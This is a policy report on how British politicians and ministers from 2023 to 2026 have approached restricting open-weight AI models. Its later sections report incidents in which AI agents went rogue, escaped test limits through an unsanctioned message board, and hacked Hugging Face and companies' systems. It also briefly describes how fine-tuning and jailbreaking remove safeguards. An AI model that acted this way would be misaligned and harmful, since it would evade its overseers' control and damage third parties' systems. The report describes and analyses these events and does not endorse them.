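# What British policymakers think about restricting open-weight AI models

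## What open-weight models are and how a government could restrict them

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, have both released well-known open-weight models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves. Some politicians and researchers think that certain models are too dangerous to publish, while others think that limits on publication would mostly hurt the small firms and universities that build on free models. Both concerns matter to Britain, which wants more AI start-ups and runs one of the leading government bodies for testing AI.

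No known survey has asked British politicians about open-weight models. Evidence of their views has to come from speeches, written answers, committee reports and bills, and most of these concern AI in general. A politician who wants tighter rules on AI may not want tighter rules on publishing weights.

### From training to download

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. In training, the developer repeatedly feeds text through the program and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the model's predictions. Training takes enormous computing power, but anyone who has the finished file can skip it. For that reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, treats the weights as the component that matters most for regulation.

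The developer of a closed model keeps the file on machines it controls, and users send requests to the model over the internet. The developer can log or refuse requests, suspend an account, quickly tighten a filter or withdraw the model.

The developer of an open-weight model uploads its weights to a hosting site. Hugging Face, the main one, held more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, and five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Some models in that top ten were about 400 times larger than others. "Open-weight" therefore covers both small models that run on a laptop and large ones that need a rack of specialised chips, and a rule that makes sense for the large models could make no sense for the small ones.

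Once the file is on a user's own machine, the user can run the model without an account or a connection to the developer. This might appeal to a hospital that wants to keep patient records on site, but also to a fraudster who wants to avoid being monitored.

The user can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training from where the developer stopped, with a much smaller set of new examples. A law firm could fine-tune a model on its own contracts. The same procedure can remove safeguards, because a model's refusal to help with, say, a cyberattack also comes from how the developer trained its weights. Further training on examples of compliance can undo this, at what Özcan and colleagues call minimal cost and effort. They also cite research in which users weakened a model's safety training by accident, and standard tests often missed the change. Jailbreaking means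 getting round the safeguards without retraining, for instance by wording a request cleverly. It works on closed models too, but their developers can notice the trick and block it.

The developer of an open-weight model has no such remedy. If it deletes the model from the hosting site, people can still use and share the copies they have downloaded. If it publishes a safer version, the old one still works. It can forbid certain uses in the licence, as Meta did with military use, but Meta's models were allegedly used in Chinese military work anyway. A government that wants to restrict an open-weight model therefore has to act before publication or act on someone other than the developer.

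Strictly speaking, open source AI requires more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, expects a developer to release the code and enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild the system. Many "open" models come with neither, so outsiders can modify them but cannot reproduce them. British politicians often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. This does little harm in conversation, but it would matter in a statute, because an exemption for open source AI, read strictly, would exclude most of the models that people asking for one have in mind.

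### The possible restrictions

The options below are ordered roughly by how much each would hinder someone who wants to publish an ordinary general-purpose model, starting with the mildest.

| Restriction | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Developers | Disclose how they trained and tested the model and what risks they know of |
| Limits on government purchasing | Public bodies and their suppliers | Avoid certain models, for example those from a given country or those that fail a test |
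| Pre-release testing | Developers | Let examiners look for dangerous abilities before publication |
| Duties on hosting sites | Sites such as Hugging Face | Check, label or remove certain models, or record who downloads them |
| Bans on models made for one criminal purpose | Anyone who makes, holds or supplies such a model | Refrain altogether, on pain of prosecution |
| Capability threshold | Developers of the most capable models | Keep the weights closed above a set level of ability |
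| General licence | Every developer who wants to publish | Obtain permission first |

The ranking is debatable in places. A criminal ban carries the harshest penalties but does not restrict ordinary developers. The British example is the offences concerning AI-made child sexual abuse images. Purchasing limits rank near the top because private companies could still use any model they liked.

A transparency duty would change current practice. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework, and that the framework did not commit Meta to publishing anything. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Meta had followed the framework.

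How strict pre-release testing is depends on what happens after a bad result. A testing duty comes close to a licence if examiners can forbid publication, but if they can only report, the developer may publish anyway and the duty is a more demanding form of transparency. Examiners of a closed model can reasonably test it with its safeguards on, since customers will use it that way, and they can test it again after launch. Examiners of an open-weight model get one useful chance, before release, and they ought to test it with the safeguards removed, because somebody will remove them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, makes some allowance for this difference. It covers both open and closed models, but for open ones it emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to those who build on the model,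 because the developer can monitor little afterwards.

A capability threshold requires a way to measure capability, and there is no agreed one. A model's size is easy to check but only loosely related to danger. Direct tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a pathogen, measure danger more directly, but their results depend on how hard the examiners try. Özcan and colleagues favour a graded version, in which a developer may open a model further as it produces evidence that the risks are manageable. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which would probably be the main subject of political argument. The threshold would also need regular revision, since open models tend to reach the level of the best closed ones after some months.

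A general licence would make it unlawful to publish an open-weight model until an official agrees, whereas all the other options leave publication lawful unless a rule says otherwise. A doctoral student with a small model would need permission just as Meta would.

British policy has mostly relied on regulation at the point of use, which is not in the table. Existing regulators each police the use of AI in their own sector, and nobody regulates the model itself. A bank that runs a downloaded model answers to the financial regulators exactly as it would for a closed one. This approach does not cover whoever published the weights.

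### Who decides in Britain

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for most of this policy until July 2026, when Andy Burnham's incoming government split up the department. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Online safety went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and science and innovation went to the enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

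Judging by these remits, a testing duty or a capability threshold would start in the Cabinet Office, while duties on hosting sites could well fall to Lisa Nandy's culture department. Complaints from start-ups would go to Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary. The minister most directly concerned is Kanishka Narayan, the minister for artificial intelligence. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists him as attending Cabinet and holding his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department. He is therefore responsible for both security and growth.

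Two newer bodies sit above the departments. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs an AI Taskforce that directs the government's AI strategy, and he reports directly to the prime minister, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. On 30 November 2026 Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A decision as contentious as restricting open weights would very likely go to that committee.

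AISI advises and carries out tests, and has more than 100 technical specialists, but its early access to models depends on agreement. In October 2026, Narayan (2026) told MPs in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government had spent several weeks working with the AI companies and the US government to "retain" the institute's access to the most powerful models before release. This suggests that ministers have no legal right of access. The institute can download open-weight models without anyone's consent once they are published, but by then its findings can no longer prevent the release.

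Parliament can press ministers and, less often, overrule them. Select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs or peers that scrutinise government, cannot make law, but they take evidence and publish reports that ministers are expected to answer, usually within two months. Their chairs also question the prime minister together in the Liaison Committee. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), which includes a transcript of the session on 30 November 2026, shows what this questioning can achieve. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, asked about AI systems that develop faster than the means of keeping them safe. Burnham replied with four principles for controlling AI that, by Byrne's account, echoed a committee report published two weeks earlier. The exchange was about advanced AI in general.

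The July reorganisation complicated this scrutiny, because most select committees shadow a single department. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had just lost the department it shadowed, and its chair wrote to three departments about the changes on 3 August (*Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office*, 2026).

Peers and backbench MPs have two further tools. The first is to table amendments to a government bill on a related subject, which forces a minister to respond on the record and sometimes to concede. This works best in the House of Lords, where the government has no majority, although the Commons can reverse the Lords' changes. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the Lords in October 2026, is the closest current candidate for such an amendment. The second is to introduce a private member's bill, which is a bill from an MP or peer who is not a minister.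 Few of these pass. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, used one to propose a central AI authority. Although it did not become law, Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26 Alert Sample* lists a reference to it in evidence that a campaign group, Human Rights Solidarity, gave to a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026.

### From the 2023 white paper to December 2026

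The government's preference for regulating uses predates the present wave of AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds it already in place in 2018 and quotes a government paper of July 2022, which said "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023 took the same approach. It gave existing regulators five broad principles to apply, and created no new regulator and no duties on developers.

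By then ChatGPT had appeared, and ministers were less sure this was enough. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and set up the AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Unlike the EU, the government still declined to regulate the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

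Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful AI models. The promise did not cover whether those companies could publish their models' weights. A year later, Ritchie and colleagues noted that the new government had yet to act. Özcan and colleagues still expected an AI bill before the end of 2025, but none came.

Pressure for legislation returned on 14 September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include duties on those who develop AI as well as on those who use it, which would be a clear break with regulation at the point of use. The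 committee's call was about AI in general.

Narayan came closer to the subject in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He said that increasingly capable models are "distributed openly" and that this makes it impossible for Britain to isolate itself. He concluded that the country should work through its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and added that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary". On 30 November, Burnham set out a plan for an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

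On 6 December, Reynolds told the BBC that Britain should not pass a law to slow or regulate frontier AI, or legally require independent testing before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he feared losing access to the most advanced models. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks vanish. He was talking about frontier AI, and his worry about access applies much more to closed models than to open ones, because a supplier cannot withdraw a file that British users already have.

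As of December 2026, Britain appears to have no law that limits the publication of general-purpose weights. Özcan and colleagues found no framework aimed at open-weight AI in July 2025. The measures that Narayan announced to Parliament in October 2026 cover cyber defence, incident response and the checking of developers' claims, but not publication. The same day, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he urged companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but there was no penalty for ignoring this appeal. The evidence here comes from statements by ministers and researchers, which is weaker than a reading of the statutes themselves. General law, such as data protection or the criminal law on assisting an offence, might still apply to a particular release.

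## The case for leaving open models unrestricted

British politicians who defend open models usually argue that these models help small firms compete with large ones, so the government should leave them alone unless it has a strong reason to step in. On this view, such a reason would apply only to the most powerful models. These politicians rarely argue that developers should be free to publish any model, however capable.

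The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) gives the fullest parliamentary version of this case. The committee, a cross-party group of peers chaired by the Conservative Baroness Stowell of Beeston, took evidence from 41 expert witnesses. Written submissions were due by 5 September 2023, according to the inquiry's official page, UK Parliament's *Large language models*, so most of the evidence concerned open models much weaker than today's.

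### What the Lords committee concluded

The committee treated openness as a spectrum, from downloadable models to models that never leave the laboratory. It used the term "open access" rather than "open source", which most politicians use, because people disagree about what "open source" covers.

Witnesses gave several reasons to value open models. They tend to be cheaper and easier to get hold of. Moez Draief, who ran the AI company Mozilla.ai, described a "virtuous circle" in which more people can experiment with the technology. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that openness made models more transparent and let a community of users improve them. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, cited the precedent of the early internet, when open source software enabled companies such as Google to compete with Microsoft.

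Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company known for its open image generators, warned that governments had done too little to protect digital competition in the past and had ended up with "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". He asked for "open innovation and competition" to become an explicit aim of AI policy.

Few of Britain's AI companies were likely to build large language models of their own, which strengthened the case for open models. Of the roughly 3,170 companies, 60 per cent were micro-businesses, 28 per cent were small and only 4 per cent were large. The committee concluded that the country would benefit most from a mixture of open and closed technology.

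The committee also took the dangers seriously. Google DeepMind told it that the spread of dangerous abilities from a published model was "irreversible". One example was LLaMA, a Meta model that leaked onto the online forum 4chan, where users reportedly turned it into hate speech chatbots within two weeks. Defenders of openness can use the same example, since Meta had restricted access to the model and still lost control of it. The committee noted that hackers, spies and disgruntled employees had breached well-protected systems before, so a closed model could still be leaked or stolen.

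The report called a complete ban "disproportionate and likely ineffective". It asked the government to make market competition an explicit policy objective and to ensure that regulation did not stifle "low-risk" providers of open models. But it also asked AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, to find ways of tracking models after release, to standardise their documentation, and to review how far it was safe to publish the weights of some types of model. And it called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models, saying that relying on voluntary promises from a few firms "would be naïve". A government could therefore follow all the report's recommendations and still restrict some open-weight releases.

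### Why the committee feared regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The committee worried as much about unintentional capture as about lobbying. In unintentional capture, officials who lack technical knowledge rely on a small circle of industry experts, absorb their assumptions, and write rules that keep newcomers out.

Safety rules could plausibly favour large companies with closed models. Testing costs a company money before it earns any, and a firm with billions in revenue can bear that cost more easily than a firm of ten people. Rules that assume developers can monitor their users would suit companies that sell access to closed models, but open developers would find them almost impossible to meet. Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, told the committee that large AI businesses must not be allowed to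 form a "government-protected cartel" based on "speculative claims of AI risk". The firm had its own interest in the matter because it invests in start-ups.

The committee described a race in which open and closed developers were each "seeking a beneficial regulatory framework". It named an industry group on each side: the Frontier Model Forum, led by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, for closed developers, and the AI Alliance, backed by Meta and IBM, for open ones. Lobbying by both sides weakens the capture argument as a defence of openness in particular. If officials are easy to capture, an open developer could also capture them and win an exemption that the public would be better off without.

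The committee also looked at individual appointments. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the institute and the taskforce it grew out of, had put money into AI businesses. His department said he had agreed to sell some holdings, and the committee found nothing to suggest that his investments had affected policy. It still wanted people in such posts to confirm publicly within six months that they had dealt with their conflicts of interest.

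It proposed that the department and the regulators measure how new policies and standards affect competition, have internal critics challenge draft policies, train officials better, and consult publicly on proposed technical standards. These measures would not directly limit or protect open models, but are meant to keep companies from writing any limits they would gain from.

### The government's reply and Stowell's plea

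Michelle Donelan, the Conservative science secretary, answered in April 2024, agreeing that open source AI would have an important role in promoting competition and innovation but seeing "a balance to strike" over open releases of the most powerful models (Donelan, 2024). She said any future intervention would be "nuanced, targeted" and aim to spare "valuable open-source activity". She offered little on regulatory capture beyond the existing rule that recruits to the institute's research unit declare their interests.

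In a letter of 2 May, Stowell (2024) welcomed the assurance on open source but objected to the reply on regulatory capture. She wrote that declaring interests was not enough, and that even an unfounded perception of closeness between AI policy and technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust. She asked again for competition to be an explicit objective. In a second letter on 16 May, Donelan (2024) replied that competition was already a core aim of the government's plan for digital regulation, and restated her commitment to promoting open source AI "where it is safe to do so". By then the two Conservatives hardly differed on open models, but they disagreed about how far to trust the process that would set the limits.

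Labour was in office and preparing its promised AI bill by the time peers debated the committee's report on 21 November 2024 (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). Stowell urged ministers to avoid "policies that limit open-source AI development" and not to shut out innovative smaller firms. She said the peers had heard on a visit to San Francisco that attempts to legislate on frontier models in California had raised concerns among both big technology companies and small start-ups.

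Later in the same speech, she said it was important for "the riskiest and most capable models" to face some safety requirements, although her earlier sentence, taken alone, sounds like opposition to any limit on publishing weights. She feared that a low threshold would catch too many businesses, and she asked for an assurance that new tests would apply only to the largest and riskiest models. She did not say whether an open model that failed those tests should stay unpublished.

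Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI* also reported her calling open source development "key" to safeguarding competition and economic dynamism. It added that OpenUK, an industry body for open technology, had shortlisted her for an award. Her views were already on record in the committee's report, so the shortlisting is poor evidence of influence, but it does show that the industry regarded her as an ally.

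Lord Kamall, another Conservative member of the committee, asked Lord Vallance, then the science minister, what the government thought about the range of open and closed models and whom it was consulting. Vallance did not address the question. He said that the planned law would cover only a small number of developers and that measures should not "restrict responsible innovation". His statement was consistent with either leaving open models alone or restricting a few of them.

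### Support in policy and spending

Labour ministers have since been warmer about open source than Vallance was that afternoon. In February 2025, the science department was asked in a written question what assessment it had made of the economic impact of open source AI. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that open source could support growth and innovation, improve transparency and help AI safety research, and that ministers would weigh these benefits against the risks (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). She gave no figures and cited no assessment. Researchers have tried to measure the economic effects, but her answer reads more like a statement of goodwill than a conclusion drawn from their work.

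Clark also pointed to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's 50-point programme of January 2025, which commits the public sector to open sourcing "where possible" when it develops and deploys AI tools. The commitment covers only the government's own software, so it gives private developers no right to publish theirs. A department can also keep a tool closed if it decides that opening it is not possible.

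A year later, DSIT reported in its progress update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), that it had met 38 of the 50 actions. In their forewords, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and Liz Kendall, then science secretary, praise free public computing for researchers and start-ups, new data centres and a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies. Neither foreword mentions open source, though some of this money may well help firms that use open models.

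Kanishka Narayan made open source much more prominent in a speech during London Tech Week on 10 June 2026. He said that Britain "has always chosen to open up new technologies", citing the web and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. He predicted that the best AI tools would come from people who share their code rather than from "a handful of companies" working in private. Computer Weekly's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* also quotes him praising Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, for having "removed barriers to building".

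The web and AlphaFold are appealing but limited precedents for open-weight models. The web is a set of shared technical standards, and AlphaFold does one scientific job. Neither is a general-purpose model that could help with, say, a cyberattack once a user had removed its safeguards.

The measures that came with the speech were modest. According to the UK Government's *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026), they consisted of:

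- over £500,000 worth of computing, or 160,000 GPU-hours, for the strongest projects from a hackathon that the department had run with the chipmaker Nvidia (a GPU-hour is one specialised AI chip running for an hour);
- a scheme pairing the winners with mentors from the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, the government's in-house AI team;
- a board of ten British-based developers under the age of 30, which Narayan chairs and which gives them "a direct line into government".

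The AI Summit London (2026), the conference where he spoke, put the package at more than £500 million, a figure a thousand times too high. Vallance told peers in 2024 that Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, would have more than 5,500 chips. At that size, the whole machine would provide 160,000 GPU-hours in about 29 hours. The research group Epoch estimated for the Lords inquiry that renting the computing to train a large language model might cost $40 million to $100 million. The fund is enough to turn prototypes into working tools, but far too small to pay for training a British rival to the leading models.

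The winning projects fit that scale. One helps Londoners find libraries and public toilets, another finds patients who have been missed on NHS waiting lists, and a third drafts claims for business grants. The announcement describes all of them as tools, not new models. The distinction matters because a tool's code can be open source even if the tool sends its questions to a closed model.

The government was already supporting such work through its Open-Source Fellowship, which brings experts from British universities into the incubator to build tools for public services, from education to policing. Meta, which publishes open-weight models and has an interest in how Britain treats them, funded the fellowship. The arrangement need not be improper, but it is the kind of industry link that the Lords committee wanted to encourage only with stronger safeguards.

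This spending does not imply that ministers oppose limits on release. The tools can run on models far below any threshold that a government is likely to set, and four months after praising openness, Narayan urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Still, the package might make limits somewhat harder to introduce. It gives a board of ten young open source developers regular access to the minister, and the announcement mentions no similar board for people who worry about open release.

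### How far the argument reaches

These speeches and schemes rest on the claims that open models make it cheaper to enter the market, spread control over the technology, and let the state build its own tools. Each claim is plausible for ordinary models, but their support for publishing the most capable models is much more uneven.

Open models cut costs by letting many firms build on one expensive training run. Epoch expected the cost of developing a leading model to reach between $600 million and $3 billion within about three years. The Lords committee also cited an academic chatbot that took six hours and a few hundred dollars to train. Training it cost so little because its makers started with LLaMA, which Meta had already paid to train.

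A start-up can also avoid training costs by paying for access to a closed model, often for very little at first. An open model adds the freedom to alter it and some protection against the supplier raising its prices or withdrawing the service. For many businesses a middling model is good enough. The committee expected open models to appeal to users "who do not require cutting edge capabilities". A limit on only the most capable models would have little effect on these businesses.

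Losing the strongest open models would hurt a start-up more if it competes against products that run on the best closed models. Stowell proposed applying the rules only to the largest and riskiest models, but this would not fully protect such a firm. If a law stopped Meta from publishing its strongest model, a ten-person company in Leeds would have no duties under that law but would still lose the model it was going to build on. The defenders' case would be stronger if they showed how many British firms are in this position, but Stowell and Clark asserted the general benefit without trying to count them.

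The claim about control supports open release closer to the frontier. If only second-rate models are open, the companies that own the best ones keep most of the power that worried Brooks and Lawrence. The Competition and Markets Authority, the British competition regulator, similarly wanted "a range of models pushing at the frontier", some open and some closed, in work that the committee cited. Anyone who defends open release mainly as a check on concentrated power therefore has a reason to resist a capability threshold, even a high one.

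Open release gives users lasting control over the version they have downloaded, but the original developer still decides whether to publish the next one. If only a few rich companies can afford to train strong open models, the supply depends on their strategy. Criminals can also do anything with the weights that a start-up can. The committee observed that the features that let a community improve an open model quickly can also spread its malicious use.

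The claim about public services gives the least support to unrestricted publication, although it sounds the most practical. A department needs a model's weights to run and adapt it in-house, but a developer can supply them without publishing them. The Lords committee recommended exploring an arrangement in which an outside developer would build a model to the government's standards and license the government to run it on secure public infrastructure. The committee thought using an off-the-shelf model too risky and building one from scratch ill-suited to government.

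Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer and director of a healthcare AI company, made a related proposal in the November 2024 debate. He wanted Britain to train a family of medium-sized models on linked NHS records so that the health service would not depend on closed models from OpenAI or Google. Academics and businesses outside the NHS would pay to use the models through an online interface. The plan would give Britain sovereign AI, meaning AI it controls well enough to rely on if foreign suppliers withdraw, but the models would be closed to everyone else.

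Protecting open models "below the frontier" is also difficult because the frontier moves. Viscount Camrose, the Conservative AI minister in 2023, told the Lords committee that the government would be "very much in favour" of open models if their abilities could stay at the level of that time, but he worried about the next generation. Several generations have arrived since then, and open models keep catching up. "Below the frontier" could mean below the best models of the day, but then the protection would extend to more dangerous abilities every year. It could also mean below a fixed level of ability, which would keep the danger steadier. As training methods improve, however, smaller and cheaper models would reach that level too, and the limit would begin to restrict the universities and small firms that Stowell wanted to spare.

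## How ministers balance openness and security

Since 2023, ministers from both main parties have broadly said that they welcome open models, worry about the most powerful ones, and want more evidence before deciding on limits. Their views on regulating frontier AI in general have changed more, especially since July 2026. A cyber security bill might now give ministers some power over the developers of open-weight models, although they have not promoted it as a measure about open models.

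### Waiting for evidence

Viscount Camrose, then the Conservative AI minister, gave evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 28 November 2023, about four weeks after the Bletchley summit. Baroness Stowell asked how he would avoid regulatory capture, and he raised open source himself in his reply. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he said the government would not have done a good job if the winners in AI were simply the companies that had won before. More open source would give smaller companies a better chance, he said, but it also carried risks that officials had found extremely complex.

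Stowell then asked whether the government was "open to open source". Camrose replied, "We are open to evidence on open source." He worried that models "an order of magnitude more powerful" would get into the wrong hands. When Stowell began to sum up his position, Camrose said he was "wrestling with" the issue.

Camrose judged open models by what they could do, which points towards a capability threshold. But he did not say how to measure an order of magnitude, or what the government would do when a model reached it.

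Camrose said the government had no "philosophical objection" to legislation, but that nobody in the world yet had the evidence to justify a law on frontier AI. He suspected that binding requirements would come eventually. Until then he relied on the largest AI companies, which had agreed to hand over their models for testing. The Bishop of Leeds asked what would happen to a business that ignored the government's safety suggestions. Camrose answered that the business might be breaking an existing rule, and that if not, its refusal would be evidence that the government needed to regulate quickly.

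This strategy suits closed models better than open ones, because a law passed after a dangerous release can still make a developer withdraw a closed model. The threat of regulation also works only on companies that care about British law. When Stowell asked whether Chinese companies had signed the testing agreements, Camrose said "not with us, anyway". Most of the signatories were American, and one, Mistral AI, was French.

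The Conservative government responded to the consultation on its white paper in February 2024. It now expected that countries would eventually need binding rules for the most capable general-purpose systems, but it still wanted to understand the risks before writing any. It thought openness had on the whole been good for innovation and accountability. It also saw growing support for testing the most powerful systems before release, including openly released ones. This went slightly further than Camrose had, because it implied that releasing a system openly would not exempt a developer from testing it. Michelle Donelan kept to the same position in her letters to Stowell that spring.

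### Labour's promise and the missing bill

Labour's June 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would seek to legislate on those developers but did not include an AI bill in its programme for the session. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, said in November 2024 that he would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. By the summer of 2025 he was instead talking about a broader bill, also covering copyright, in a later session.

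A law of the kind Kyle first described would have only partly affected open-weight developers. It would have required a company such as Meta to submit its strongest models for testing, if Meta was among the handful of companies covered. Ministers never published a draft, so it is unclear whether the testers could have stopped Meta from publishing a model that did badly. The promise also selected companies by how advanced their models were at the time. A developer a year behind the leaders would probably have escaped the law, even if it published weights with abilities that had worried ministers a year earlier.

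Ministers never formally abandoned the bill, and several pressures that had little to do with open models probably contributed to the delay. The dispute over copyright made any AI bill harder to pass. The US administration that took office in January 2025 disliked AI regulation, and Britain wanted American investment. Paul Sandle of Reuters later wrote that the government saw AI as a driver of growth and took a light-touch approach, closer to that of the United States than to the EU's.

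Labour ministers then moved towards closing individual gaps. In February 2026, Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, recalled that Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, had promised legislation to deal with any gaps in AI regulation. Onwurah asked Kanishka Narayan, by then the AI minister, whether anyone had finished the analysis needed to find them. He said he had "not seen a single look" at gaps across AI as a whole. His department had examined online safety, found that some chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act, and asked Parliament for powers to cover them. He offered to ask regulators outside his department whether they had done similar reviews.

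Regulating by sector makes it easy to miss problems that belong to no single sector. The publication of model weights matters to the police, the health service, banks and the intelligence agencies, but none of their regulators is responsible for it. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* concluded that Britain still had no "legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, listed ten gaps, including a lack of safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.

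### What regulation at the point of use leaves out

In a written answer on 23 February 2026, Narayan restated the government's position that, because AI has so many applications, regulators should deal with "the vast majority" of systems "at the point of use". He did not specify the exceptions, but he mentioned new offences for tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images and said the government would act where evidence showed a need.

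Narayan defended the doctrine at greater length two days later, in a session published in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said that existing law, including on privacy and equality, applied to AI as it did to any other statistical method, and that regulators in most fields checked compliance after a product was in use. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, pointed out that medicines need approval before anyone can sell them. Narayan replied that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet", but said that this time the government had also built AISI, which could examine models before release and help companies reduce the risks.

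Chakrabarti was not satisfied. Three regulators had told the committee that none of them could stop a new AI product from going on sale. Narayan did not dispute this, but he called the combination of voluntary testing before sale and enforcement afterwards "an appropriate starting position".

Nobody in the session mentioned open-weight models. Narayan came closest when he described an AI summit in Delhi, where delegates had talked about putting small models on people's own devices to give them privacy and "the power in their palms". Developers often publish the weights of such models, and a model that runs offline on a phone has some of the advantages that supporters of open models describe. But Narayan was talking about access to AI in poor countries, and his remarks do not show that he supported open publication or opposed limits on it.

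The doctrine works reasonably well when a hospital or bank runs a downloaded open model, because regulators can easily find the organisation and it has strong reasons to obey. But if a fraudster abroad uses the same model to commit a crime, regulators have no business to inspect, and the police may never identify the fraudster.

With a closed model, the authorities could at least ask the developer for records of the fraudster's requests. A closed developer often counts legally as a user of its own model because it handles people's data and offers them a chatbot, while a developer that only publishes weights does neither. The doctrine therefore tends to place more duties on closed developers than on open ones, though no minister seems to have intended this.

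Voluntary testing was supposed to cover the period before release. In December 2025, AISI reported that testers had defeated the safeguards of every system they tried. Onwurah, who attended the session as a guest, asked Narayan whether he still felt confident in the testing. He said he would never be so complacent as to call himself "deeply confident", but that the institute's expertise gave him some assurance. She also asked whether he would give the institute a basis in law. He replied that its access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally" and that he had seen no reason to change its design. His answer addressed whether AISI could get models to test, but Onwurah was partly concerned with what happens when the tests go badly. For an open model, that matters more than access, because publication ends the chance to fix it.

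Narayan also described the Bletchley summit as a "very insular, elite conversation" about long-term risks and was glad that governments now talked more about harms people were already experiencing, such as online abuse of children. This was a reasonable priority for a minister responsible for online safety, but a less promising basis for a policy on powerful open models, because the main argument for restricting them concerns rare and severe misuse that may not have happened yet.

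### The incidents of summer 2026

By August, Narayan was speaking differently about regulation. In late July, OpenAI had revealed that one of its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had gone rogue. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cyber security tests. Narayan, whom Andy Burnham had just promoted to attend Cabinet, told Sandle that ministers would consider regulating advanced models if voluntary testing no longer protected the public well enough. "Of course, we will look at it," he said, if regulation seemed the right tool. He wanted to focus on outcomes rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism".

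Narayan's position changed slightly. In February he had seen no reason to alter the voluntary system, but in August he named the failure of voluntary testing as a condition for replacing it. He did not say how to decide when it had failed. Camrose had said something similar in 2023, so Narayan had arguably returned to the old Conservative position.

Narayan also told Sandle that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model developed by Western companies. That limit matters for open weights because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in November, Chinese developers were increasingly producing open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control after release. The voluntary system seems to have had the same gap in 2026 that Camrose had admitted to Stowell in 2023, and by then it left out more of the important models.

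Onwurah raised the incidents in a letter to Narayan on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She wrote that several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test in July by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and had hacked Hugging Face. She asked what the incident meant for Britain's safety framework, whether companies had to report such events, how confident the government was in their testing before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She gave him two weeks to reply. She also objected to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public research funder.

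Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, but it was the victim here, and the agents came from a developer of closed models. The incidents therefore strengthened the case for supervising what companies do inside their own laboratories, whether or not they publish anything. They are weak evidence that open publication is dangerous. Someone worried about open weights could still argue that OpenAI and Anthropic could at least investigate and change their own systems, whereas an agent built on downloaded weights might be running on a machine that only its operator can see. Onwurah did not make this argument or mention open models. Her safety questions were all about frontier developers.

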